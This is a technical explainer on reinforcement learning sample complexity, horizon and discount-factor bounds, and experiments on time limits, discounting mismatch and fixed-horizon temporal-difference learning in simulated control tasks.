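Backward induction and value iteration both need the transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them has to learn from experience. Its sample complexity is the number of observed transitions it needs to guarantee a result within ε of the best value with probability at least 1−δ. The guarantee can't be certain because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner.

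The amount of experience an agent needs depends on how it gets its data. The easiest source is a generative model, a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state. Kakade credits this idea to Kearns, Mansour and Ng. An office robot with such a simulator could try the coffee trip from the lab a thousand times without walking back there. The hardest case is one unbroken run, in which the agent can only learn about the state it is in. An agent that can return to a start state, but cannot choose any other, falls between the two.

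### Learning from a simulator

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, found the rate for discounted reward. Their method draws the same number of samples from every pair of state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and runs value iteration on the estimated model. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, it needs about

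$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

samples, up to a constant factor, to estimate every action value to within ε. An action value is the discounted reward from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. Azar and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The ε in this formula is an error in the raw discounted sum. If ε̄ is the error as a fraction of the maximum value, then ε = ε̄/(1−γ), and the rate becomes

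$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\,\bar\varepsilon^{\,2}}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}.$$

Two of the three factors of 1/(1−γ) appear only because the error is measured in raw units. If the error is normalised, meaning multiplied by 1−γ, one factor remains. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore multiplies the experience required by 1,000 if the raw error stays fixed, and by 10 if the normalised error does. Azar and colleagues state their upper bound for raw errors below 1, which correspond to normalised errors below 1−γ.

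The remaining factor reflects a real difficulty. Suppose a machine pays 1 per step and survives each step with probability p, which the agent has to estimate. The machine's discounted value is 1/(1−γp). If p and γ are both 0.99, the agent needs about 250,000 samples for a standard error of 0.005 in the normalised value. If both are 0.999, it needs about 2.5 million, because it needs to see about 2,500 breakdowns in either case and the more durable machine breaks down a tenth as often.

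Earlier proofs had a fourth factor of 1/(1−γ). They allowed each estimated transition to cause an error proportional to the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), and added these errors up over about 1/(1−γ) steps. Azar and colleagues instead use the variance of the discounted sum, which is at most 1/(1−γ)². Because this variance includes the randomness of all the steps, the standard deviation from a typical step is about 1/√(1−γ), much less than the worst case.

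### Why a time-dependent policy can be easier to learn

If every estimated action value is within ε of the truth, the stationary policy that picks the action with the highest estimate can still lose up to 2ε/(1−γ), because it may repeat the same small mistake at every step. To guarantee a loss of at most δ this way, the agent has to estimate the values to within about (1−γ)δ, which takes about 1/(1−γ)² times as many samples as estimating them to within δ.

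Kakade avoids this penalty in the T-step problem with phased value iteration. This method performs backward induction, but in each round it draws m fresh samples for every state and action to estimate the average value of the next state. It returns the decisions from all T rounds, which together form a time-dependent policy.

The decision for k steps left is based on the assumption that the agent will then follow the decisions for k−1 steps left, which it does. The estimated value therefore differs from the policy's true value only by the sum of T sampling errors. If each error is at most ε/(2T) in normalised units, the policy is within ε of the best. Ignoring logarithms, a batch of about T²/ε² samples is enough for this accuracy, and there are SAT batches, so the total is about SAT³/ε². A stationary policy taken from the last round would not satisfy the assumption, because it uses that round's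 decisions at every step. Kakade remarks that he does not see how to prove the same bound for a stationary policy.

Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, found a similar advantage in discounted problems, where some stationary policy is always optimal. They consider value iteration in which every round has an error of up to ε. After many rounds, the stationary policy from the last round can lose up to 2γε/(1−γ)², and they argue that this bound is tight. Their alternative keeps the rules from the last m rounds and uses them in rotation, starting with the most recent. The resulting periodic policy loses at most

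$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)} .$$

At γ = 0.99, the error bound for a stationary policy is 19,800 times the error of one round. Rotating through ten policies reduces this to about 2,070 times, and rotating through a hundred reduces it to about 312 times but requires storing all hundred. The bound never falls below 198 times, however many policies are used.

Rotation helps because the errors differ between rounds. Suppose an error in the last round makes the agent wait in a corridor when it should walk on, and each step of waiting loses 1. A stationary policy waits forever and loses 100 in discounted reward at γ = 0.99. A periodic policy loses only 1, because the agent waits once and then a rule from an earlier round moves it along.

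Later work also closed the gap for stationary policies when the agent has a simulator. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang proved in 2020 that the agent can pool all its samples into one estimated model, find the best stationary policy for that model, and match the rate of Azar and colleagues for the policy itself. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) tightens the bounds for this approach when the permitted failure probability δ is very small, both in environments that stay the same and in those that change from step to step.

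### Mixing time and horizon time

Without a simulator, an agent has to reach a state to learn about it, and it may earn little reward on the way. Kearns and Singh study this setting and begin with the time even a good policy needs to earn close to its long-run return. In the undiscounted case, this is the ε-return mixing time, the number of steps after which the policy's expected average reward stays within ε of its long-run value from every starting state.

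One example has two states and one action. The agent starts in the first state, where it gets no reward, and on each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving permanently to the second, where it gets a reward of 1 per step. Its long-run average reward is 1 per step, but its expected average since the start comes within 0.1 of that only after about 10,000 steps. No learning algorithm can do better, because the agent has only one action.

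For the discounted case, Kearns and Singh use the horizon time, the cut-off time for the raw discounted sum, which depends mainly on 1/(1−γ). The designer controls the horizon time through γ, whereas the mixing time depends on the environment and the policy. At γ = 0.99, the first state in the example has a normalised value of only 0.09, and the rewards from the first 459 steps determine this value to within 0.01. The discounted objective requires less experience here because it gives little weight to a reward that takes a thousand steps to reach.

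For both objectives, Kearns and Singh prove that the number of steps needed for learning is polynomial in the number of states, the relevant time T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the largest reward. In the undiscounted case, the agent's actual average reward over those steps comes within ε of the best long-run average among policies that mix within T steps. But in the discounted case, the agent stops in some state with a policy that is near-optimal from that state. Its early mistakes carry the most weight in a discounted sum, so later rewards cannot make up for them as they can in an average.

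The standard mixing time is the number of steps after which the probability of being in each state is close to its long-run value. The return mixing time can be much shorter. If a policy quickly reaches a group of states that all give the same reward, its average reward settles even though the probability of being in each of those states may take very long to settle.

An agent usually doesn't know such times in advance. Kearns and Singh first present their algorithm with T as an input, then remove this requirement. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) studies the same problem for an agent that uses a simulator to find a policy with high average reward. It proves that the number of samples needed to estimate the span cannot be bounded by any function of S, A and the span. Its algorithm estimates the diameter D instead, and needs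 about SAD/ε² samples when ε is small.

### How Kakade judges an agent during one unbroken life

Kakade wanted a guarantee that requires no assumption about mixing and covers more than the single state in which the discounted algorithm stops. He counted the steps at which an agent does not act near-optimally and called this number the sample complexity of exploration.

The discounted test applies at every step t. The agent passes if its expected normalised discounted reward from t onwards, given its history, is within ε of the best possible value from its current state. The expectation covers the agent's actual future behaviour, including any further exploration. An agent that has already learned the best policy can therefore fail if it is about to spend a hundred steps on a detour. Strehl, Li and Littman adopt the same definition.

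The T-step test needs a counter, because the best T-step policy depends on the steps left. The counter starts at 0, rises by 1 per step and returns to 0 every T steps, which divides the agent's life into blocks. If k steps remain in the current block at step t, the agent passes when

$$\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+k-1} r_i\,\Big|\,\text{history up to }t\Big]\;\ge\;\frac1T\,V_k(s_t)-\varepsilon .$$

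With T = 100, for example, the test at step 230 covers the rewards from step 230 to step 299. If the deadline were always a fixed number of steps ahead, tests at successive steps could require contradictory behaviour. With a two-step horizon, an agent that can shirk or deliver would have to shirk now and deliver at the next step to pass the current test, but shirk again at the next step to pass the following test.

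Dividing by T makes the test easier to pass near the end of a block. With k steps left, an agent can lose at most k/T, so every agent passes once k is at most εT. At T = 100 and ε = 0.1, every agent passes during the last ten steps of each block.

The two tests give different results for the agent that maintains a machine and then overruns it on the last step of a block. With T = 1,000, this agent passes the T-step test at every step, because it follows the best plan in the first block and no policy can earn anything afterwards. Under the discounted test with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it fails on 206 steps, the last being the one on which it breaks the machine. It passes at every step after that.

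### Upper and lower bounds for exploration

Kakade's upper bound comes from a modified version of R-max, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz. The agent treats a state as known once it has tried each action there m times. When it plans, it assumes every unknown state gives the maximum reward forever. The best plan under this assumption either collects nearly as much reward as any policy could, or has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state, where the agent learns something.

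If the agent fails the T-step test, its chance of reaching an unknown state before the block ends is therefore at least of order ε. It can make at most mSA such visits before it knows every state, so it goes through at most about mSA/ε bad blocks of T steps each. The value of m depends on how accurate the estimated model has to be. With m samples, the total error in the S transition probabilities for one state and action is about √(S/m). Errors build up over T steps, so this total should be about ε/T, which gives m ≈ ST²/ε². Ignoring logarithms, the number of steps on which the agent fails is then at most about

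$$\frac{mSAT}{\varepsilon}\;\approx\;\frac{S^2A\,T^3}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

The upper bound doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. The bound for discounted reward is the same, with the cut-off time in place of T. Kakade's lower bound for the T-step case is about SAT/ε, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of m. In an environment with ten states, four actions, T = 100 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 40,000 steps and the upper bound about 400 billion, before constants and logarithms.

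In deterministic environments, the upper and lower bounds on the number of steps where the agent fails match up to a constant factor. The agent needs to try each action in each state only once, and each first try can cause failure on at most T steps, so with S states and A actions it fails on at most SAT steps. Some deterministic environments force any algorithm to fail on a number of steps proportional to SAT.

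The general upper bound contains S²A, the number of transition probabilities, while the lower bound contains only SA. This gap left open whether an agent must learn an accurate model before it can act well. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online timeline of the field, credits Strehl, Li and colleagues with showing in 2006 that it need not. Their algorithm estimates action values without building a model, and the experience it needs grows in proportion to SA.

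*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) later reduced the dependence on γ to 1/(1−γ)³ as well. When each action leads to at most two possible next states, the number of failing steps is about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) in raw units, or SA/((1−γ)ε̄²) after normalising. This is the same rate as with a simulator, where the count includes all samples. Here it includes only failing steps, so the agent may take many more steps than this before its last mistake.

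Learning an accurate model is still useful if the agent does not yet know which rewards it will have to collect. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) describes how researchers reduced the number of T-step episodes needed to prepare for any reward function from T⁵S²A/ε² to T³S²A/ε². According to *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preparing for a fixed list of M reward functions can reduce the leading term to SAT³/ε², with only logarithmic factors in M.

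### Whether longer horizons are harder

Most bounds for T-step learning used to grow with a power of T, partly because of units, as in the discounted case. *Open Problem* (Jiang and Agarwal, 2018) asks how much of this growth remains once the units no longer matter. Practitioners find long horizons hard, yet the best bounds of the time depended on the horizon only superficially. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the difficulty and asked for a lower bound that grows with T when those assumptions are dropped.

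The work that followed caps the total reward of an episode at 1. This is weaker than requiring each reward to be at most 1/T, because it allows a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The work also assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the agent can use a transition seen at step 3 to learn what may happen at step 300.

Under these conditions, Wang, Du and colleagues showed in *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (2020) that the number of episodes needs to grow only as a power of log T. Their algorithm achieves this by evaluating a finite list of candidate policies on trajectories it pieces together from stored transitions, but it takes too much computation to be practical. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the result counts episodes, not time steps. For the same number of episodes, an agent takes a thousand times as many steps if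 each episode lasts a million steps instead of a thousand.

In 2021, Zhang, Ji and Du gave an efficient algorithm whose required experience also grows with log T. Li, Wang and Yang removed the dependence on T the same year, but their bound grows exponentially with the number of states. In 2022, Zhang, Ji and Du removed it with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Their analysis approximates time-dependent policies with stationary ones. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million deterministic stationary policies however large T is, whereas the number of time-dependent policies grows exponentially with T. The algorithm's performance is still compared with that of the best time-dependent policy.

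Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, reduced the leading term to SA/ε², which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. The table below compares this with the earlier results listed in their paper. Its last column is for ten states, four actions, ε = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and all logarithms except log T.

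| Result | Episodes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, efficient, with log T | (SA/ε² + S²A/ε) · log T | 110,000 |
| 2022, without T | S⁹A³/ε² | 6.4 trillion |
| 2026, without T | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 64 billion |
| Lower bound | SA/ε² | 4,000 |

In this example, the bound with log T is by far the lowest of the three upper bounds, and it would stay below the 2026 bound until T had about 3.5 million digits. The 2026 result matters for theory because it shows that the horizon drops out of the leading term altogether as ε becomes small. Zhou and colleagues name the S⁸A³ term as the main open question. If it could be eliminated, learning over any number of steps would be no harder, in the worst case, than learning when each episode has a single decision.

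They remove log T by using the fact that, with non-negative rewards, the best value from a state never falls as the number of steps left increases. If the agent rounds each value down to a multiple of 0.01, the value in a given state can change at most a hundred times, however long the horizon. With ten states there are therefore at most 1,001 rounded tables of values, and the estimated model needs to be accurate only for these, instead of for T tables. Rounding can exaggerate the randomness among values that lie close together, so the algorithm rounds only those far from the average and bounds the effect of the rest separately.

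Zhou and colleagues also show that the last few steps of a long episode add little reward. When T is greater than the number of states S, the best T-step reward is at most 1 + S/(T−S) times the best (T−1)-step reward. With ten states and T = 1,010, the last step adds at most 1%. The algorithm therefore plans for a slightly shorter horizon and reserves the end of each episode for exploration.

*Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) covers learning from a fixed set of recorded data, without exploration. It reports that simple model-based methods can avoid any dependence on the horizon if the true transition model belongs to a known finite list.

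The leading term of the 2026 bound is about SA/ε̄² episodes of T steps each, or SAT/ε̄² transitions, where ε̄ is again a fraction of the maximum total. For discounted reward, the normalised rate of Azar and colleagues is SA/((1−γ)ε̄²) transitions. At the same effective horizon, T = 1/(1−γ), the two are equal up to logarithms when ε̄ is small enough, so both objectives need about the same amount of experience.

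The equality depends on transitions that stay the same from step to step. If they can change at every step, a T-step agent has T separate sets of probabilities to learn. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* gives a best possible rate of about SAT³/ε² episodes when each reward is at most 1. After normalising, this is SAT/ε̄² episodes, T times as many as with fixed transitions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes one of the three factors of T to a union bound, which makes a guarantee hold at all T steps at once. But a union bound usually adds only a logarithmic factor, so the extra sets of probabilities are the more likely cause. For the same normalised accuracy, doubling the episode length doubles the number of episodes the agent needs and quadruples the number of steps.

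## Experiments on time limits and discount factors in simulated tasks

Deep reinforcement learning experiments often mix the two objectives. Researchers train an agent to maximise discounted reward, stop each episode after a fixed number of steps, and score the agent on its total undiscounted reward. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) describes this undiscounted total as the usual measure of performance.

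A common test is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is weighted less than 1% as much as an immediate reward during training, although both count equally in the score.

*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) illustrates the mismatch between discounted and long-run reward with a long corridor. The agent can stay at the entrance for a small reward ε per step, or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step. Staying has the higher discounted value whenever ε is greater than γ^H. With H = 500 and γ = 0.99, this holds for any ε above 0.0066, although walking collects far more reward in the long run. If γ is barely high enough to reverse the choice, the two options have almost the same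 value at the entrance, so a small error in the learned values can still keep the agent there.

### Showing the agent the time left

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two purposes a time limit can have. It may be part of the task, as when a robot has to travel as far as it can in 300 steps, or it may only interrupt training so that the agent can practise from a variety of starting states.

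When the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues add the time left to the agent's input. Without it, the agent can't distinguish states that differ only in the time left, and the Markov assumption fails. In their simplest example, an agent can stay in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1, so it should jump on the last step. An agent that can't see the time left can do no better than stay in A when T is 3 or more. Pardo and colleagues state this for every T above 1, but at T = 2 an agent that jumps with probability ½ at each step gets an average total reward of 0.25.

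An agent that cannot observe the time can also have trouble when the best policy does not depend on time. In a small grid world, reaching one corner gives a reward of 50 and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and every episode ends after three steps. An agent should head for a goal if one is within three steps of its starting cell and otherwise stay put, and a stationary policy can do this. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents with Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of action values and updates it by bootstrapping.

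| Agent | What it learns from at the time limit | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | the last reward only | heads for the nearest goal, even if it is out of reach |
| With the time left | the last reward only | heads for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stays put |
| Bootstrapping at the limit | the last reward plus the value of the last state | heads for the goal that pays more |

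The standard agent goes wrong because bootstrapping spreads value to cells from which it cannot reach a goal in time. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. From cells further away, the episode continues after two thirds of the agent's moves, so it learns a value of −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 times the value of the next cell. This gives values of 31.3 at two steps from the goal, 19.7 at three and 12.0 at four. An agent four steps away cannot reach that goal in time, but it sets out anyway. Methods that add up the actual rewards to the end of each episode, without bootstrapping, do not have this problem.

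A driving task shows how the time left can affect how much risk an agent should take. The agent is stuck behind a line of cars, nine places from an exit, and earns a reward of 1 only if it gets there in time. Staying in line has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. If the agent is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake. With two steps left, it should stay in line first, which gives it a 90% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 88% if it overtakes first.

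For this task Pardo and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method. The agent with a clock learned to adapt its choice to the distance and the time left. Without a clock, the agent learned suboptimal strategies that varied with the random seed.

They then compared PPO with and without the time left as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each. At γ = 0.99, the two versions often improved together until the one without this input levelled off, as on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. As a robot improves, it reaches the time limit more often, so states that look the same produce more conflicting returns. At γ = 1, the conflict is larger because rewards far ahead count in full, and PPO without the time input often diverged.

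Agents that aren't given the time can still do well. Pardo and colleagues mention Atari games, where a five-minute limit rarely takes effect, and tasks in which the distance travelled roughly indicates the time. A low γ also reduces the confusion caused by not knowing the time, because it gives little weight to what happens at a distant limit.

The clock changed the robot's behaviour as well as its score. With a limit of 300 steps, the Hopper agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The jump adds distance, and the fall that would follow comes after the last counted step. The robot sacrifices its balance much as the agent in the earlier example overruns its machine on the last step.

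### Time limits that only interrupt training

A photo finish is a bad habit if the robot is supposed to keep hopping. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues keep the time limit in training but do not treat it as the end of the rewards. At a real ending, such as a fall, the agent learns from the last reward r alone. At the time limit, as at any ordinary step, it learns from

$$r+\gamma\,\hat v(s'),$$

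where v̂(s′) is its current estimate of the value of the state in which the episode stopped.

Leaving out the second term shortens the agent's horizon. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step and always sees the same state, so the state's true value at γ = 0.99 is 100. If training stops every 50 steps and counts each stop as a real ending, one step in 50 appears to be the last. The learned value then satisfies v = 1 + 0.99 × (49/50) × v, which gives about 34, the same as lowering γ to about 0.97.

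Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on Hopper and Walker2d with short training episodes. They give the length of the Hopper episodes as 200 steps in one place and 300 in another. The corrected Hopper agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. On both robots, the corrected agents clearly outperformed standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps.

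They also built a task with no natural end, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit reached far more targets than the standard agent.

The correction also explained an earlier result about experience replay, in which the agent stores past transitions and learns from them repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had found in 2017 that a large store could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in a grid world with a limit of 200 steps. When they added bootstrapping at the limit, learning became much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference. How often an agent runs out of time depends on its current behaviour, so if it treats time limits as real endings, old transitions give it outdated information.

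OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, originally gave the learning algorithm the same signal, "done", whether the task had ended or something outside it, such as a time limit, had interrupted it. Pardo and colleagues removed the part of Gym that enforced time limits and handled the resets separately. In 2022, Gym replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" for an ending that is part of the task and "truncated" for an outside interruption. Its successor, Gymnasium, uses the same two signals.

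The designer still has to decide which kind of limit a task has. If the score is the total reward over exactly 1,000 steps, the limit is part of the task, and bootstrapping at step 1,000 would credit the agent with rewards it will never receive.

### Training with a discount, scoring without one

In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) measured how the discount factor γ used in training affects an agent's total undiscounted reward on Hopper, over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They used TD3, an algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate their value. They tested discount factors from 0.9 to 1, with five random seeds for each.

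Agents did best at about γ = 0.99, with an average score of roughly 3,200. At lower values, they did not plan far enough ahead. At higher values, learning became unstable and scores fell, although they should have improved because γ = 1 matches the score exactly. The best effective horizon was therefore 100 steps, a tenth of the episode. The bounds on fictitious discounting favour γ = 1 − 1/T, or 0.999 here, but they compare the best policies under each objective and do not account for how hard those policies are to learn with a neural network. Tessler and Mannor expect the best γ to vary with the task and the algorithm.

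### Fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning

Part of the instability comes from bootstrapping, in which temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. When a formula or network computes both estimates from the same weights, updating one also changes the other.

For example, suppose an agent estimates the value of one state as w and the value of the next as 2w, where w is a single learned weight. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. If the agent learns only from moves from the first state to the second, each update adds α(2γw − w) to w, where α is the step size. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update, from 1 to about 107 after 50 updates. Estimates can diverge like this when an agent combines bootstrapping, function approximation and learning from data that another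 policy produced. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad".

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the feedback by learning a separate value function for each number of steps ahead. The update for horizon h is

$$V^h(s)\leftarrow V^h(s)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma V^{h-1}(s')-V^h(s)\big],\qquad V^0(s)=0.$$

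The update for horizon h uses the estimate for horizon h−1, so no value function bootstraps from itself. V⁰ is correct from the start. V¹ therefore has a fixed target and can converge, which gives V² a stable target, and so on up to the longest horizon, H. In the one-weight example, each horizon now has its own weight, and all of the weights eventually reach 0. The method also works with γ = 1, because every sum is finite.

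De Asis and colleagues tested fixed-horizon TD learning on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem that can make ordinary TD learning diverge. They ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 steps each, with γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 100. The weights swung widely at first, then consistently converged and gave the correct value of 0 in every state. They also proved that the method converges when its value estimates are linear in the weights. The proof needs further assumptions when the agent learns to choose actions rather than evaluate a fixed policy, including that errors at shorter horizons stay smaller than errors at longer ones.

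The agent must keep a separate value function for each horizon and update each one at every step. If it only has to evaluate a fixed policy, it can add up n actual rewards before it bootstraps, which reduces the work to about n − 1 + H/n operations per step. With H = 100 and n = 10, this is 19 operations instead of 100. An agent that is learning to act cannot easily use this shortcut, because the best action may differ at each horizon and the shortcut skips most horizons. It can instead use one neural network with a separate output for each horizon.

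De Asis and colleagues compared the method with Q-learning in a maze where a random action replaces the agent's choice 75% of the time. The best policy takes about 62 steps on average to get out. Looking 16 steps ahead worked considerably better than looking 32 or 48 steps ahead, while 8 steps was too short. Q-learning performed about equally well at the four discount factors whose average horizons matched these lengths. With so much randomness, distant rewards added more noise than useful information.

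They then used a neural network with 64 horizons to land a simulated spacecraft. Over 30 runs, it improved more steadily than DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. DQN diverged immediately when γ was 1. Neither method used a target network, a slowly changing copy of the network that DQN normally uses for stability. Adding a target network improved DQN slightly, but it still did worse overall.

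The agent always acts on the values for its longest horizon, which is a form of receding-horizon control. Even when learning is stable, the agent can procrastinate because its deadline keeps moving.

### Why a discounted critic can help

Zhang and colleagues used fixed-horizon learning to investigate why discounting helps when the score is undiscounted. They studied PPO, which has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. Most implementations apply discounting only in the critic. They varied the critic's γ between 0.95 and 1 on six simulated robots, with 30 runs for each setting. The best γ was always below 1. The agents could see how much time had passed, so a lack of time information cannot explain the result.

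A lower γ may help by reducing noise from random events far ahead. To test whether this was the only reason, Zhang and colleagues gave the critic extra simulated transitions to average over. At γ = 0.99 the extra transitions had roughly the effect they expected, but at γ = 1 they sharply reduced scores on four of the six robots. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a critic with γ = 1 makes worse estimates for states it has not trained on.

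Zhang and colleagues then replaced the discounted critic with fixed-horizon critics at γ = 1. When the network learned values only up to horizon H, an intermediate H usually gave the best score. When it learned values for all horizons up to 1,024 and the agent used those for horizon H, the longest H was almost always among the best. In this second design, the network's shared layers had to support every horizon regardless of H. Zhang and colleagues conclude that long horizons make it harder for those layers to learn useful features. The evidence is indirect, and they switched off an averaging technique that PPO normally uses, so the size of the effect may differ in standard PPO.

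Zhang and colleagues also considered the reverse case, in which discounted reward is the true objective. In theory, the actor should then multiply its update at step t by γ^t, as one of Guo and colleagues' methods does, but most implementations leave this factor out. Zhang and colleagues compared both versions on two robots at six discount factors each, and scored them on discounted reward. The version without the factor still did better in 8 of the 12 cases.

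To find out when this would fail, they reversed the sign of the reward partway through each episode, when γ^t first fell below 0.05. At γ = 0.99 this happens after about 300 steps. Rewards after that point barely affect the score, but earning them requires the opposite behaviour. The version without the factor now lost by a large margin in 10 of the 12 cases, because it gave early and late steps equal weight when it updated the actor. A third version used the late steps mainly to train the network's shared layers. It improved on the version with the factor in the eight original cases where that version had lost, and roughly matched it when the reward changed sign. Late experience can therefore help an agent learn useful features even when the late rewards are a poor guide to action.

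### Changing the rewards instead of γ

If a high γ makes learning unstable, a designer can keep γ low and change the rewards. Tessler and Mannor's reward tweaking learns a replacement reward from pairs of recorded trajectories. It adjusts the reward until the trajectory with the larger undiscounted total also has the larger discounted sum. Tessler and Mannor prove that such a reward exists for any γ above 0, though in general it has to depend on the time step.

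Tessler and Mannor use a grid world with a puddle to illustrate the problem they want to solve. The agent gets a reward of −1 for each ordinary step and −0.5 for each step in the puddle, until it reaches the goal. When the agent is two ordinary steps from the goal, going there gives a discounted return of −(1 + γ), while staying in the puddle forever gives −0.5/(1−γ). Staying gives the higher return when γ is below about 0.71, close to the critical value of 0.7 that they report for their grid. Below that critical value, an agent with the original rewards stays in the puddle and gets a total reward of −11, while the best possible total is −6.5.

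On Hopper, reward tweaking raised the average score at γ = 0.99 from about 3,200 to 3,400. It also helped at lower discount factors, although the results varied more between runs. It did not fix the instability above 0.99, and it took much more computation. The evidence is modest because it comes from a 6% gain on one robot, with five runs per setting.

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ may not help at all when an agent can loop between states. In their example, moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1. From the second, the agent can finish for a reward of −1 or return to the first for a reward of γ. Each loop adds γ − 1 to the total reward, so the total falls without limit if the agent loops forever. But from the first state, looping forever has a discounted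 return of −1, while finishing has −(1+γ), so an agent that maximizes discounted return loops.

Yin and colleagues say that this happens however close γ is to 1, but that depends on the reward for going back rising with γ. If that reward stays at 0.9, the agent finishes whenever γ is above about 0.966, as Blackwell's theorem would suggest.

One of Yin and colleagues' remedies is to add a terminal value. They prove that this can align the two objectives in some environments, but a badly chosen value can reverse them. The CartPole task gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent keeps a pole upright, so balancing it forever gives a discounted reward of 100 at γ = 0.99. When they set the value of the final state to 100.1, one of their two learning algorithms dropped the pole within ten steps. With a final value of zero, the same algorithm balanced it for the full 500 steps.

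Yin and colleagues' second remedy resembles reward tweaking. It ranks recorded trajectories by total reward, assigns the larger discounted sums to the better trajectories, and spreads the correction evenly over each trajectory's rewards. They tested it on two walking robots with episodes of up to 8,000 steps, using two learning algorithms and five runs per setting. Agents trained on the corrected rewards at γ = 0.99 finished with higher scores than agents trained on the original rewards at either γ = 0.99 or γ = 0.999. The researchers think γ = 0.999 did poorly because discounted sums above 1,000 are hard for a neural network to fit.

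### A lower γ as protection against overfitting

A shorter horizon can also help an agent that plans exactly but has an inaccurate model. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that when an agent estimates its model from data, planning with a lower γ than the one used to score the policy can produce a better policy. With an exact model, lowering γ cannot improve the policy.

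Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step, or make an irreversible leap that gives no reward at first. If the leap succeeds, the agent then receives 1 per step forever. If it fails, the agent receives nothing. The true chance of success is 10%, so at γ = 0.99 the agent should stay. But if it has seen only one leap, and that leap succeeded, it estimates the chance at 100% and leaps. This happens 10% of the time. An agent that plans with γ = 0.4 never makes this mistake, because the delay makes even a certain success worth less than staying.

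More data removes the advantage of the lower γ. After ten observed leaps, the agent with γ = 0.99 makes the mistake only if at least six succeeded, which has a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The lower γ can also lead the agent to reject the better action. If the true chance of success were 90%, the agent with γ = 0.4 would still stay, which has a normalised value of 0.5 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.89 for leaping. A low γ in effect biases the agent against delayed rewards, which helps when the evidence for them is weak and misleading.

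The possible loss from the bias has a simple limit. If γ* defines the score and the agent plans with a lower γ and an exact model, its normalised value falls short of the best by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^*-\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This follows from the largest possible difference between the two discounted sums. With γ* = 0.99, the limit is 0.5 at γ = 0.98 and 0.9 at γ = 0.9, so it is weak unless the two discount factors are very close. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. In practice, a designer can tune γ and raise it as the agent collects more data.

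### Harm after the last step

Most of these experiments reset the simulator after each episode, so the state the agent leaves behind has no effect on the next episode. A Hopper agent that dives forward as it reaches the time limit at step 300 starts the next episode upright and undamaged, and its score would be the same if the fall had destroyed the robot.

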